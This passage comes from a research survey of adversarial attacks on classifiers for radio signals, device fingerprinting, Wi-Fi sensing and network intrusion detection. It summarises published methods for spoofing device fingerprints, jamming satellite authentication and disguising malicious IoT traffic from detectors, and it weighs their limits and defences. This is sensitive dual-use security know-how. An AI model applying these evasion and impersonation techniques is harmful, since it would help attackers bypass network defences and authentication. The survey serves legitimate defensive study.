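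Under the minimum-mean-squared-error rule, the attacker chooses the transmission that arrives closest to a scaled copy of d, within the power budget. The budget determines λ, and a search determines the scale γ. With λ = 0 the formula reduces to channel inversion, and as λ grows it approaches the maximum-power rule. In the simulations, an untargeted attack with the maximum-power rule did the most damage at most power levels, and targeted channel inversion did poorly.

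Knowing H_ar exactly is a strong assumption, especially when the receiver only listens and gives the attacker nothing to measure. An attacker who knows only the channel's statistical distribution can mount a weaker attack by drawing many random channels from it, computing a perturbation for each, and taking the first principal component of those perturbations. Kim and colleagues concluded that knowing the channel helps more than knowing the exact input, since a universal perturbation built for the true channel did better than attacks based only on the distribution. Their black-box results were also less favourable to the attacker than Sadeghi and Larsson's. When the surrogate had one more hidden layer than the target, the attack did about as well at high power as one that ignored the channel.

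### Attacking several receivers at once

A perturbation tuned to one channel usually works poorly on another. Signals reaching two receivers in different places undergo different phase rotations, so the contributions that add up at the first receiver largely cancel at the second. When Kim and colleagues designed an attack for one of two receivers, it had no effect on the other. An attacker who wants to fool only one receiver gets this selectivity without extra effort, but an attacker facing a network of monitoring stations has to overcome it.

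The simple approach is to compute a perturbation for each receiver and transmit a weighted sum. A joint design does better by combining the gradients first:

$$\delta \propto -\sum_{i} w_i \, H_i^{*}\, \nabla_x L_i$$

Here H_i is the attacker's channel to receiver i, L_i is that receiver's loss for the attacker's chosen wrong label, and w_i is the weight given to that receiver. The attacker repeats the calculation for each possible wrong label and keeps the result that fools the most receivers.

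When an attack on two receivers counted as successful only if it fooled both, the joint design beat the weighted sum at every power level. Equal weights worked best when the channels had the same statistics. When the second channel's fading had twice the variance of the first, weights of 2/3 and 1/3 worked better, with the larger weight on the weaker link. The attacker still needed to know both channels, both classifiers and both inputs.

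### Tests with software-defined radios

Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022) tested the attack on hardware in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications Deep Neural Networks*. They used two software-defined radios, in which software generates and processes the samples, at 5 GHz with 10 MHz of bandwidth. Computing a new PGD perturbation for every stretch of signal is too slow at that bandwidth, so they used universal perturbations, which a transmitter only has to add to its signal. They also computed a separate perturbation for each modulation scheme, which fooled the classifier more often than a single one for all schemes. This adds almost no overhead, because a transmitter knows its own scheme and rarely changes it.

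In the main test, one radio sent the signal with the perturbation already added. Moving from simulation to a real link of 4 feet (1.2 metres) lowered accuracy by 5.4% on clean signals and 3.7% on perturbed ones, so the attack still worked over a real channel. Between 4 and 16 feet the signal weakened by 11.8 dB, but accuracy changed by less than 1% for both clean and perturbed signals. Sandler and colleagues also transmitted Gaussian noise of the same strength, and the perturbation's own values in shuffled order. Neither reduced accuracy much, which shows that the perturbation worked because of its pattern rather than its added power.

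These perturbations worked without any knowledge of the channel, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues. The set-up probably explains the difference. The signal and the perturbation travelled together, so the channel rotated both by the same amount. Sandler and colleagues also added random phase rotations while computing the perturbation, and found this crucial. Their links were short and mostly had a clear line of sight, which made the attack much easier than over a simulated channel that gives each sample its own fading value.

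They then moved the perturbation to a separate transmitter and added random delays so that the two signals weren't aligned in time. They describe the resulting loss of effectiveness as moderate. This result is the closest to a real third-party attack, but a cable synchronised the two radios' clocks, which prevented the small frequency mismatch that independent radios would have. Flowers and colleagues had found in simulation that a mismatch of 0.1% of the sampling rate raised the classifier's accuracy on perturbed signals by about 10%.

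In simulation, adding enough noise after a universal perturbation eliminated its effect, while PGD perturbations computed for each signal still worked when the noise was as strong as the perturbation. Universal perturbations were also poor at causing a particular error. They pushed most signals towards the same few labels, whatever the target.

### Timing and knowledge of the target

Perturbations computed for one signal are much more sensitive to timing than universal ones. In Flowers and colleagues' simulations, a shift of four samples raised accuracy on perturbed signals by 20%. In *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024) compared shifted perturbations with noise of equal energy. On RML2016.10a, a weak FGSM perturbation shifted by more than ten samples did no more harm than the noise. On a second task, telling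 Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G signals apart, shifted perturbations were much less effective but still did more harm than noise.

Zhang and colleagues also say that shift invariance no longer holds when the shift is a fraction of the classifier's window. But they tested only perturbations computed for specific inputs, so their results don't contradict Sadeghi and Larsson's findings on universal perturbations.

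An attacker who waits for a transmission before responding misses its beginning. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) measures how much this delay weakens attacks on device identification. The attacker can use a packet's publicly known opening to synchronise, but can't perturb the part that has already passed. An attack can still work with gaps in the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues removed 300 of the 512 samples from their perturbations against the Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G classifier, and the perturbations still did more damage than noise of equal energy.

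They also varied how much the attacker knew about this classifier, a recurrent network that was about 91% accurate without an attack. The table gives the network's accuracy under FGSM and under DeepFool, which moves an input step by step across the nearest decision boundary. The PSR of the FGSM perturbations was −12.1 dB throughout.

| What the attacker's surrogate had in common with the target | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under DeepFool |
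|---|---|---|
| Everything (white-box) | 12.8% | 8.1% |
| Same design, different random starting weights | 19.7% | 38.4% |
| Same layers in the same order, different sizes | 34.8% | 61.9% |
| Same type of network, different number of layers | 35.6% | 58.0% |
| Nothing (a convolutional network) | 48.4% | 77.0% |

Random guessing among three protocols would be right 33% of the time, so FGSM made the classifier no better than guessing, even when the surrogate had a different number of layers. DeepFool was stronger than FGSM only in the full-knowledge row. It fits its perturbation closely to the surrogate's decision boundary, which differs from the target's. Its last figure also reflects a much weaker perturbation, with a PSR of −20 dB. White-box rankings of attacks are therefore a poor guide to which would work best against an unknown receiver.

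### Hiding a signal from an eavesdropper

A transmitter that perturbs its own signal avoids many of these problems, because it has the exact signal and controls the timing. However, its intended receiver also picks up the perturbation and has to decode the message despite it.

*The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (Hameed, György and Gündüz, 2019) simulated a partner who doesn't know about the perturbation and an eavesdropper who classifies each block of 128 I/Q samples. The perturbation took up about 7% of the block's energy, a PSR of about −11.5 dB. At an SNR of 20 dB, the eavesdropper's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 1.7% on 8PSK, which encodes bits in eight phases, and from 99.6% to 7% on QPSK, which uses four. But the eavesdropper recognised BPSK, which uses two phases, 76% of the time, and a frequency-based scheme called CPFSK 96% of the time. Random noise of the same size hardly helped.

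The partner's errors also depended on the modulation. With error correction and an SNR of 10 dB, BPSK, QPSK and two frequency-based schemes had no bit errors, but the errors for 64-QAM were severe, because it packs 64 possible symbols into the I/Q plane and a small displacement can turn one into another. Hameed and colleagues reduced the damage by including the partner's error rate in the optimisation, but 64-QAM still had many more errors than without a perturbation.

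Flowers and colleagues measured how much extra power a transmitter needs to offset the errors its perturbation causes. With a perturbation 8 dB below a BPSK signal, the transmitter needed about 2 dB (nearly 60%) more power to match the error rate of an unperturbed signal at an SNR of 10 dB. An eavesdropper at that SNR still identified the signal 20% of the time. For 16-QAM, a perturbation 4 dB below the signal corrupted about 16% of the bits even without noise, and could hurt the intended receiver more than the eavesdropper.

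Sandler and colleagues measured a smaller increase in bit errors on real radios. With a perturbation 14 dB below the signal, the average bit error rate was less than 1% higher than with noise of equal strength. This figure excludes the errors caused by the noise itself.

This kind of protection weakens with distance because the transmitter can't predict the noise at the eavesdropper's receiver, which partly masks the perturbation. Hameed and colleagues' basic scheme helped only above an SNR of about −5 dB, though below that the eavesdropper did badly even without it. The eavesdropper can also adapt by training its classifier on signals with many different noise levels, introduced in a planned order. This made the classifier much more accurate on perturbed signals.

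### Keeping the perturbation inside the signal's band

Eavesdroppers can also weaken an attack by filtering. A receiver normally removes frequencies outside the signal's band before classifying it, and gradient attacks tend to spread their energy over the whole spectrum. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Dual-Domain Constraints*, using a simulated dataset of 26 modulation schemes at an SNR of 18 dB. At a PSR of −20 dB, where the perturbation is 2 dB weaker than the noise, four standard attacks changed 92% to 98% of the classifier's correct answers without a filter and 41% to 45% with one.

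The filter lowered the perturbation's power relative to the signal's by only 1.3 to 1.6 dB, about a quarter to a third, but the fooling rate fell by more than half. This suggests that the attacks relied heavily on frequencies that carry little of the signal.

Wen and colleagues addressed this with a version of PGD that passes the gradient through the same filter at every step, so the search favours changes that will survive filtering. The attack then keeps the perturbation only at the samples that, according to a heat map, most influence the classifier. It changed 92.8% of correct answers before filtering and 90.2% after it. With three other filter designs and wider bandwidths, it still changed 88% to 90%. The transmitter needed full knowledge of the eavesdropper's classifier, and Wen and colleagues leave unknown classifiers and the effect of fading to future work.

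A transmitter can change the modulation itself, so that the deception doesn't depend on which classifier the eavesdropper uses. In one scheme from *Secure Communication via Modulation Order Confusion* (Wang and Wang, 2026), a transmitter with a small set of symbols sends them as members of a larger set. For example, each of QPSK's four symbols could have four stand-ins among the 16 symbols of 16-QAM. The transmitter picks one of the four at random each time, and the intended receiver, who knows the grouping, maps it back. If the transmitter uses all the stand-ins equally often, the signal has the statistics of real 16-QAM, so even a perfect classifier would identify it as 16-QAM.

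The disguise also makes the partner's receiver less accurate, because 16-QAM's symbols lie closer together and are harder to tell apart in noise. Wang and Wang therefore choose the probabilities to make the disguise as convincing as possible within a set bit error rate. They reason that perturbations have little effect on older classifiers, which rely on features chosen by experts. In simulation, their disguise fools both older and newer classifiers. Hameed and colleagues had found that their perturbations also worked against a decision tree using such features, so the disguise's advantage may depend on which features the eavesdropper uses. If the transmitter has a single antenna, the partner needs a modified receiver. With several antennas, the transmitter can send signals that combine into the original modulation at the partner's receiver, which then needs no changes.

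## Device fingerprinting and Wi-Fi sensing

Two radios of the same model that send the same bits still produce slightly different waves, because no two sets of analogue parts are identical. In radio-frequency fingerprinting, a classifier learns these differences to identify which device sent a signal.

Several manufacturing flaws contribute to the fingerprint. An oscillator that runs slightly fast or slow shifts the carrier frequency, so the received samples rotate steadily around the origin of the I/Q plane. If the circuit's I and Q branches amplify unequally, or aren't exactly 90 degrees apart, points that should lie on a circle form an ellipse instead. A power amplifier that isn't perfectly linear flattens the signal's peaks. *From Identification to Discovery* (2026) combines such flaws in a single function F_i for each device i:

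$$y(t; i) = h(t) * F_i(s(t)) + n(t)$$

Here s is the intended signal, y is the received signal, h is the channel's response and n is the noise. The symbol * is convolution, which adds up the signal's delayed echoes. The classifier has to recognise F_i even as h and n change.

Fingerprinting appeals to makers of cheap Internet of Things (IoT) devices because the receiver does all the processing, so the sensor needs no extra parts or computation. Software can change a device's network address but not its oscillator. An attacker can use a stolen password from any transmitter, but replaying a recorded fingerprinted signal means sending it through another radio, which adds its own flaws. The receiver's hardware also affects the fingerprint, so what an access point observes depends on the particular pair of transmitter and receiver, according to *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep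 Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025).

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *On a General Theoretical Framework for Radio Frequency Fingerprint-Based Authentication* that even a highly accurate classifier may have learned the channel rather than the hardware. For example, if each device stayed in one place while researchers collected the training data, the classifier could have learned to recognise locations.

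### Making a receiver misidentify a device

Ma, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, attacked a system that identifies ten LoRa devices. LoRa is a long-range, low-power radio technology for sensors. The receiver, a USRP N210 software-defined radio, stood two metres from the transmitters with a clear line of sight. The researchers trained a convolutional network and two kinds of recurrent network, an LSTM and a GRU, and all three were more than 92% accurate on packets from later days.

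When the attacker knew everything about the convolutional network, FGSM made it misidentify 87.2% of packets, and PGD 96.2%. Making packets appear to come from one particular device took more power. PGD achieved this for 21.3% of packets at a PSR of −30 dB, 71.6% at −25 dB and 98.9% at −5 dB.

The misclassification rate under universal perturbations levelled off at 90%, however strong the perturbations were. A strong perturbation makes every packet look as if it came from the same one of the ten devices, so the tenth of packets that really came from that device are still classified correctly.

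In Ma and colleagues' most demanding test, the attacker knew almost nothing about the target. They trained a GRU surrogate on ten devices and used its universal perturbation against a convolutional network that identified ten others. They also started the perturbation late, as a real attacker would. A LoRa packet opens with eight identical chirps, each lasting about a millisecond at the settings they used. They allowed two chirps for detection and up to another millisecond for processing and travel time, so the perturbation missed the first 25% to 37% of this opening. It still caused errors on 81.7% of packets at a PSR of −18 dB, while noise of the same power had almost no effect.

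In separate timing tests, the late perturbation did less damage than a complete one of equal power, but increasing its power largely closed the gap. The late perturbation did more damage than one repeated continuously without trying to synchronise it.

Ma and colleagues added all of these perturbations in software, not over the air. They altered the classifier's input, which was a spectrogram (a picture of the signal's frequencies over time) processed to remove the channel's influence. A real attacker would have to find a radio signal that produces the altered spectrogram. The PSRs measure changes to the spectrogram, so they don't translate directly into transmitter power.

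### Imitating a particular device

An impostor usually wants to send their own message under someone else's identity. Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026), in *Replicating the Signature*, did this with Bluetooth by measuring the target transmitter's flaws and building them into a new signal. The attacker had no access to the victim's receiver or classifier.

Their neural network takes the phase of a recorded signal and estimates eight flaws, such as the frequency offset and I/Q imbalance. A fixed formula then rebuilds the signal from these estimates and the decoded bits. In simplified form, training solves

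$$\min_{\Phi} \; \lVert \mathrm{Mod}(d, \hat{\Theta}_{\Phi}(x)) - x \rVert$$

where x is the recording, d its bits, Θ̂ the estimated flaws, Φ the network's parameters and Mod the formula that builds the signal. If the rebuilt signal matches the recording, the estimates must be roughly right, so the attacker never needs to know the true values. The attacker can then replace d with any message and keep the target's flaws.

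When Albousayri and Hamdaoui fed the forged signals directly into a classifier for 12 devices, it attributed more than 97% of them to the intended device. With 31 devices, the rate fell to between 39.6% and 50.3%, depending on the version of the attack, because more devices had similar flaws. Guessing would succeed about 3% of the time. An ordinary PGD perturbation reached about 63% against 12 devices, but it needed full access to the victim's receiver and classifier and corrupted nearly 15% of the message's bits.

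Over the air, the attacker's own transmitter shifted the signal's frequency by about 870 Hz. That is less than one part in two million of the 2.4 GHz carrier, and it rotates the signal's phase by only about 11 degrees over the 220 samples that the classifier uses. Even so, measuring the shift and cancelling it in software raised the attack's success rate by up to 20%. An attacker's hardware therefore adds errors to the transmission, but the attacker can measure and remove those that are constant.

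Attacks succeeded less often as the signal weakened. Classifiers that received the change in phase from one sample to the next were the hardest to fool and the most accurate on genuine signals from new locations and channels.

The set-up favoured the attacker in some ways. Both sides used the same model of software-defined radio, which probably made it easier to imitate what the victim's receiver would observe. The classifier also had to choose one of the enrolled devices, so it couldn't reject a signal as unfamiliar.

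### Putting real radios inside the training loop

Fingerprinting suits old satellites, because many lack cryptographic protection and operators can't replace their hardware. *SATversary* (Smailes, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) attacks SatIQ, a system that authenticates transmitters on Iridium communication satellites. SatIQ reduces the opening of each message to a compact fingerprint and accepts the message if the fingerprint's distance from stored examples is below a threshold.

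A spoofer could replay a genuine opening and attach a false message to it, but the spoofer's radio would alter the fingerprint. Smailes and colleagues tried to cancel this change with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator modifies a genuine opening, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish the result from an unmodified one.

They placed real hardware between the generator and the discriminator. One software-defined radio transmitted each modified signal, a channel emulator added the fading and echoes of a satellite link, and another radio received it. The discriminator therefore evaluated the signal as it would arrive, and the generator had to correct for the hardware before transmission. When a simpler attack optimised a correction after the signal had already been through the radios, SatIQ accepted fewer than 10% of the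 resulting signals until the changes became strong enough to replace the original.

The table gives SatIQ's equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equal shares of messages. A higher rate is better for the attacker, and at 50% SatIQ does no better than guessing.

| Connection between the radios | Plain replay | Replay modified by the generator |
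|---|---|---|
| Cable only | 39.1% | 41.9% |
| Emulated rural link with a clear line of sight | 26.4% | 39.8% |
| Emulated dense urban link with no line of sight | 26.4% | 26.5% |

The generator helped most on the clear emulated link, where SatIQ's errors rose by half. It made almost no difference on the urban link, where fading dominated and the generator couldn't correct it consistently. The generator could add little over a cable because plain replay was already so effective there.

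The attack worked almost as well when Smailes and colleagues swapped in other radios of the same type. This suggests the generator had learned flaws common to that type, so an attacker could train it once and use it on several units.

Smailes and colleagues then used the discriminator as a defence. It distinguished replays from genuine messages with an equal error rate of about 0.4%, even when the replays came from units it wasn't trained on. It needs examples from only one legitimate transmitter, so the operator of a single satellite could use it. But on an older set of replays made with a different kind of radio, its equal error rate was 15.9%, compared with 7.7% for SatIQ. The discriminator seems to have learned to recognise particular attack hardware, and they recommend training it on several kinds of radio before relying on it. An attacker could also train a new generator against it,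 and the 0.4% replay result is a poor guide to how well it would detect that generator's signals.

Disrupting a fingerprint takes much less precision than copying one. Smailes and colleagues used full knowledge of SatIQ's model to compute a universal jamming signal, which made SatIQ reject half of all genuine messages at between −40 and −30 dB relative to the satellite's signal. Ordinary noise needed about −3 dB to do the same, which is at least 500 times as much power. The jamming worked without matching the phase of the satellite's signal. Messages would usually still be readable under such weak jamming, so an operator who treats the fingerprint as one warning sign among several would lose less to this attack than one who discards every message that fails the check.

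### Erasing one's own fingerprint

Anyone nearby with a receiver could use a phone's radio fingerprint to follow it even after its network address changes, so the owner might not want the phone to have one. To prevent this tracking on 4G LTE, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Radio Frequency Fingerprints via Active Adversarial Perturbation*, added an adversarial perturbation to the pilots, which are known symbols that a receiver uses to estimate the channel. Fingerprinting systems tend to use pilots because their fixed content makes small differences between devices easier to find.

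Perturbing the pilot elements too much would spoil the channel estimate and therefore the connection. Lu and colleagues used the FGSM formula but changed only the elements that most influenced the classifier. With five software-defined radios as transmitters, changing only 10% of the elements could hide the sender's identity, and no data blocks arrived with errors. Communication began to suffer only at a perturbation setting four times the highest one in these tests. A targeted perturbation of 20% of the elements hid the fingerprint better than random noise on all of them.

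The method needs the tracker's classifier, or a substitute similar enough for the perturbation to transfer. A tracker can also adapt. *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) presents an eavesdropper that analyses the signal's frequencies over time. According to the paper's analysis, a perturbation with a limited ℓ₂ norm affects only the high-frequency components.

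Random changes to a device's signal can hide its fingerprint without knowledge of the classifier. *Stay Connected, Leave no Trace* (2020) adds phase errors to a Wi-Fi signal and changes them with every frame, so an eavesdropper can't recover the device's own phase errors. *HidePrint* (Oligeri and Sciancalepore, 2024) adds controlled noise to the transmitted signal. Both schemes can still let chosen receivers use the fingerprint for authentication, which would be impossible if the device hid it from everyone.

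### How Wi-Fi signals reveal movement and identity

Wi-Fi sensing extracts information from the channel, whose effects are a nuisance in device fingerprinting. Part of a Wi-Fi signal reaches the receiver directly, and part bounces off walls, furniture and people first. At 5 GHz the wavelength is about 6 cm, so if a moving hand lengthens one reflected path by 3 cm, that echo shifts by half a wavelength and partly cancels the direct signal it previously reinforced. The effect differs between frequencies and antennas, so the movement changes the channel state information (CSI) in a distinctive pattern.

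Receivers can measure CSI thousands of times a second. A fall produces a different sequence of measurements from a wave of the hand, and people walk differently enough for a model to tell them apart. The person doesn't have to carry a device. IEEE 802.11bf, an amendment to the Wi-Fi standard published in September 2025, defines sensing measurements that should work across manufacturers, though its effect depends on whether chip makers adopt it.

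An attacker could use false channel state information (CSI) to hide a fall, imitate a gesture that unlocks something or pass as another person. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025) describes several earlier attacks that used real transmissions. WiAdv imitated gestures with radios that transmit and receive at the same time, and Wi-Spoof varied a transmitter's power to fake activity.

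### What physical limits do to attacks on Wi-Fi sensing

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tested perturbations added in software, after the receiver produced the CSI but before it reached the model. They attacked five types of model on two datasets: NTU-Fi, collected in a controlled laboratory, and CSI-Bench, collected in homes and offices with commercial devices. They used a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, with PSRs from −40 to −5 dB.

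An unconstrained attack can change one frequency at one instant and leave its neighbours alone, which a real radio channel wouldn't do. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes therefore passed each perturbation δ through a series of corrections:

$$\Pi_{\text{phys}}(\delta) = \Pi_{\ell_2}\big(\Pi_{\text{spatial}}(\Pi_{\text{temporal}}(\Pi_{\text{frequency}}(\delta)))\big)$$

The frequency step blends each change with those at nearby frequencies, because nearby frequencies pass through a similar channel. The temporal step smooths the perturbation over time, because a channel can change only as fast as the things moving in it. The spatial step correlates the changes across antennas to match real CSI, and the last step enforces the power limit.

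These corrections greatly reduced attacks on activity recognition. The table shows average attack success rates in per cent:

| Attack | Activity, NTU-Fi | Activity, CSI-Bench | Identity, NTU-Fi | Identity, CSI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, unconstrained | 53.5 | 75.4 | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| White-box, constrained | 27.1 | 19.3 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Transfer, unconstrained | 8.8 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
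| Transfer, constrained | 3.5 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Universal, unconstrained | 59.1 | 72.3 | 0.6 | 10.9 |
| Universal, constrained | 30.3 | 20.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The universal perturbations had a PSR of −10 dB throughout, while the other rows average over four power levels, two of them much weaker. This helps explain why the universal perturbations look surprisingly strong beside the white-box attacks.

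The constrained figures are probably closer to what an attacker could achieve, but they aren't an upper bound. The corrections only approximate a real channel, and Gopalakrishnan and Hailes didn't check them against over-the-air attacks. The corrections may also rule out some perturbations that a sophisticated transmitter could produce.

Activity recognition looks far more fragile than identification, and Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that identification is intrinsically easier to defend. However, an attack on activity recognition succeeded if it produced any wrong activity, whereas an attack on identification had to produce a particular wrong person. This difference alone would make the success rates against identification lower. The activities were also probably more alike to begin with. Without an attack, the models on CSI-Bench scored 99.7% or more at telling five people apart, but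 between 76.5% and 94.6% at recognising five activities. A fair comparison would need the same kind of attack on both tasks.

Larger models weren't reliably safer. On NTU-Fi activity recognition, white-box attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time against the multilayer perceptron and about 60% of the time against TimeSformer, a transformer, and ResNet-18, a deep convolutional network. The perceptron had the simplest design but between 11 and 96 million parameters, depending on the dataset, compared with at most about 8 million for TimeSformer. Size doesn't explain the results, though, because ResNet-18, with about 11 million parameters, was among the most fragile, while LeNet, with at most 3.3 million, did somewhat better. The detailed results therefore don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that smaller models are markedly less robust. The ranking also changed with the attack. Against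 universal perturbations on CSI-Bench activities, TimeSformer had the lowest average failure rate of the five models, at 25.6%, compared with 46.4% for the perceptron.

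## Network and IoT traffic: evading a classifier with valid packets

Encryption stops a device in the middle of a network from reading packet contents, but the device can still observe each packet's size, direction and arrival time. Traffic classifiers use these features. For example, a video stream brings bursts of large packets from the server, while a voice call sends small packets both ways at a steady pace.

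An operator might use a traffic classifier to catch malware, to give games a faster route than downloads, or to block a banned app. Many classifiers label a connection early, because storing long histories for many simultaneous connections takes a lot of memory. In *NetGuise*, Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026) trained four classifiers of very different designs on the first 30 packets of each connection. All four had F1 scores, which reflect both missed and false identifications, above 92%, and using more packets hardly helped.

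### What a sender can change

A sender can pad a packet with meaningless bytes, delay it or insert dummy packets, but can't send a packet early, exceed the network's maximum packet size or shrink a packet without removing data. Padding and dummy packets must also be harmless to the receiver, so either cooperating software has to strip them out or the receiving computer has to discard them. These limits are the four problem-space constraints applied to packets.

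Suppose a flow has three packets of 120, 80 and 1,400 bytes, and the maximum packet size is 1,500 bytes. The total is 1,600 bytes and the mean is 533. To raise the mean to 700, the sender must add 500 bytes to reach a total of 2,100. Only 100 of those bytes fit in the largest packet. Padding cannot lower the mean to 400, because it only adds bytes.

The sender can reach 400 by other means, but every method also moves other features:

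| Change | Packet sizes | Mean | Total | Packets | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120, 80, 1,400 | 533 | 1,600 | 3 | 613 |
| Pad the smallest packet | 120, 580, 1,400 | 700 | 2,100 | 3 | 529 |
| Pad the first and last packets | 520, 80, 1,500 | 700 | 2,100 | 3 | 594 |
| Insert two 200-byte dummy packets | 120, 80, 1,400, 200, 200 | 400 | 2,000 | 5 | 502 |
| Split the largest packet (ignoring the extra header) | 120, 80, 700, 700 | 400 | 1,600 | 4 | 300 |

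The two small packets must take at least 400 of the 500 bytes of padding, so the standard deviation falls to between 495 and 594 however the sender distributes the padding. If the classifier associates a high mean with widely varying sizes, this drop could cancel the benefit of padding. Delaying the last packet also has side effects, because the flow lasts longer and its packet rate and byte rate fall.

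Researchers disagree about which of these changes to allow. For instance, Wu and colleagues exclude packet splitting because smaller packets can change how the connection behaves and expose the sender.

### Attacks on the table of features

The easiest experiment is to apply a gradient attack to the flow statistics without modifying any packets. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) did this with 30 features of IoT traffic in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. Their most accurate detector was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. Its accuracy was 99.98% without an attack, but fell by 73 percentage points when FGSM changed each feature by a hundredth of its standard deviation. A neural network was still 95.5% accurate at the same setting. The forest has no gradient, so the attack on it used perturbations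 computed on the neural network.

The 30 features include port numbers, the protocol, a timestamp, a flow identifier and the number of packets the other side sends back. FGSM can change all of these, even if the sender doesn't control them or the new values make no sense. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations may not correspond to possible traffic. The forest's failure is therefore evidence that the model is brittle, but not that an attacker could evade it in practice. The timestamp may be part of the cause. If each type of attack in the dataset took place at a particular time, the forest could have learned to identify attacks by when they occurred, and a small change to the timestamp might then cause it to misclassify them.

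Many other studies have the same weakness. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) reviews earlier attacks on intrusion detection and repeatedly finds that they do not clearly explain how the altered features still correspond to valid traffic. One of the studies it criticises put perturbed packets back into the traffic flow, but still did not adequately explain how the traffic stayed realistic and functional.

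### IoT attacks limited to what the sender controls

A partial remedy is to sort the features by who controls them. In *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026) let an attacker directly change only a flow's duration and the number of packets and bytes sent. Totals and rates follow from these, while the ports, the protocol and everything the other side sends stay fixed.

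Their attack, Distance to Target Center (D2TC), moves a malicious flow towards the average harmless one. For a changeable feature f with starting value x₀(f) and harmless average M(f), the value at step t is, in essence,

$$x_t(f) = \mathrm{Project}\big[x_0(f) + c\,t\,(M(f) - x_0(f))\big]$$

The small constant c controls the size of each step, and the projection moves impossible values back into the valid range. For example, if c = 0.05, a flow lasts 0.2 seconds and harmless flows average 4.2 seconds, the first step adds 0.2 seconds. At each step, the attack tries changing the three features one at a time and then in combination. It stops as soon as a surrogate model labels the flow harmless, or after ten steps.

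Debicha and colleagues trained the surrogate and the target on separate halves of each dataset. They tested four fairly simple types of model, chosen because IoT networks have little computing power. One was XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its detection rate for distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim from many machines at once, fell from 100% to 14% on the BoT-IoT dataset and from 96% to 38% on ToN-IoT. Changing the duration alone was often enough to hide denial-of-service traffic, and the average change on ToN-IoT was about 0.1 to 1 second.

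D2TC still edits flow records rather than packets. It can also lower the number of packets or bytes. In practice, the attacker would have to send less traffic, and the records don't show whether the attack would still work.

In *The Role of Learning in Attacking Intrusion Detection Systems*, Domico, Noirot Ferrand and McDaniel (2026) let the attacker add to traffic but not remove anything from it. They train a small neural network, called an agent, to choose how many bytes and packets and how much delay to add to each flow. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success. Training happens beforehand on a surrogate, so the agent could run on a hijacked router or camera. The smallest agent needed 0.52 MB of memory and 5.72 milliseconds per flow. The best agent evaded detection 48.9% of the time with full knowledge of the target. PGD reached 58.9%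 but needed about 14 MB and 83 milliseconds.

The permitted changes were very large, at up to 100 kilobytes, 100 packets and 100 seconds per flow. The smallest agent added an average of 39 packets and 28 seconds of delay, which would probably ruin many attacks that depend on speed.

Domico and colleagues also varied what the attacker knew, testing four types of detector on four datasets. With full knowledge, their agents succeeded about 53% of the time, averaged over the 16 combinations. Success fell to about 30% when the attacker had traffic from the target network but not the model. It was 21% when the attacker had the model but only traffic from elsewhere, and about the same with neither the model nor the target network's traffic, so knowing the model helped little without suitable traffic to train on.

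Even with full knowledge, these agents evaded XGBoost on BoT-IoT only 3% of the time, whereas D2TC hid most denial-of-service flows from the same type of model on the same dataset. Much of the gap is probably because the two studies used different features and D2TC can reduce values that the agents can only increase.

### Finding real packets with a constraint solver

Jin and Apostolaki (2024), in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, use a constraint solver to turn features back into packets. The solver finds values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, which describe how the classifier computes its features, what the attacker may change, and what the traffic must still do. For example, a computer can't acknowledge a packet before the other side sends it, and a voice call becomes unusable if its packets arrive too late.

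PANTS begins with an ordinary attack such as PGD, which finds feature values that the classifier misclassifies. A solver then looks for a valid packet sequence close to those values. If it finds conflicts, PANTS drops conflicting values and tries again, preferring to keep those that do most to mislead the classifier.

In the three-packet example, PGD might produce a target mean of 700 bytes and a target total of 1,600, which no three packets can satisfy. If the mean affects the classifier's output more, PANTS could drop the condition on the total. The solver might then return packets of 520, 80 and 1,500 bytes.

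PANTS had a median success rate of 35.31%. This was 70% higher than the rate for Amoeba, which learns packet changes by reinforcement learning, and about twice the rate for BAP, which uses the classifier's gradient to train a network that generates perturbations. PANTS also works against random forests, because it can replace PGD with a search that uses only the model's outputs.

Success varied widely with the classifier and the attacker's position. In one test, an operator gave real-time applications, such as games, a fast route with little capacity. An app developer who controls both ends of a connection could disguise other traffic as game traffic to get better service. PANTS found a working disguise for 81.12% of flows against a simple neural network, 94.25% against a convolutional network and 99.80% against a transformer. A hijacked router could congest the fast route by making ordinary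 traffic look like game traffic. But any change the router makes to encrypted packets is detectable, so it has fewer options than the developer.

PANTS needs full access to the classifier, so it suits an operator testing its own system better than an outside attacker. Operators can also use the output of PANTS to retrain the classifier.

### Learning only from what gets through

*A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents NetMasquerade, a system that needs to know only whether traffic reached its destination. An attacker on the internet may be unable to learn more than that. NetMasquerade targets detectors that drop traffic they classify as malicious. The attacker sends probes with the same sizes and timing as the planned attack but without its harmful content, and takes a reply as a sign that the probe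 got through.

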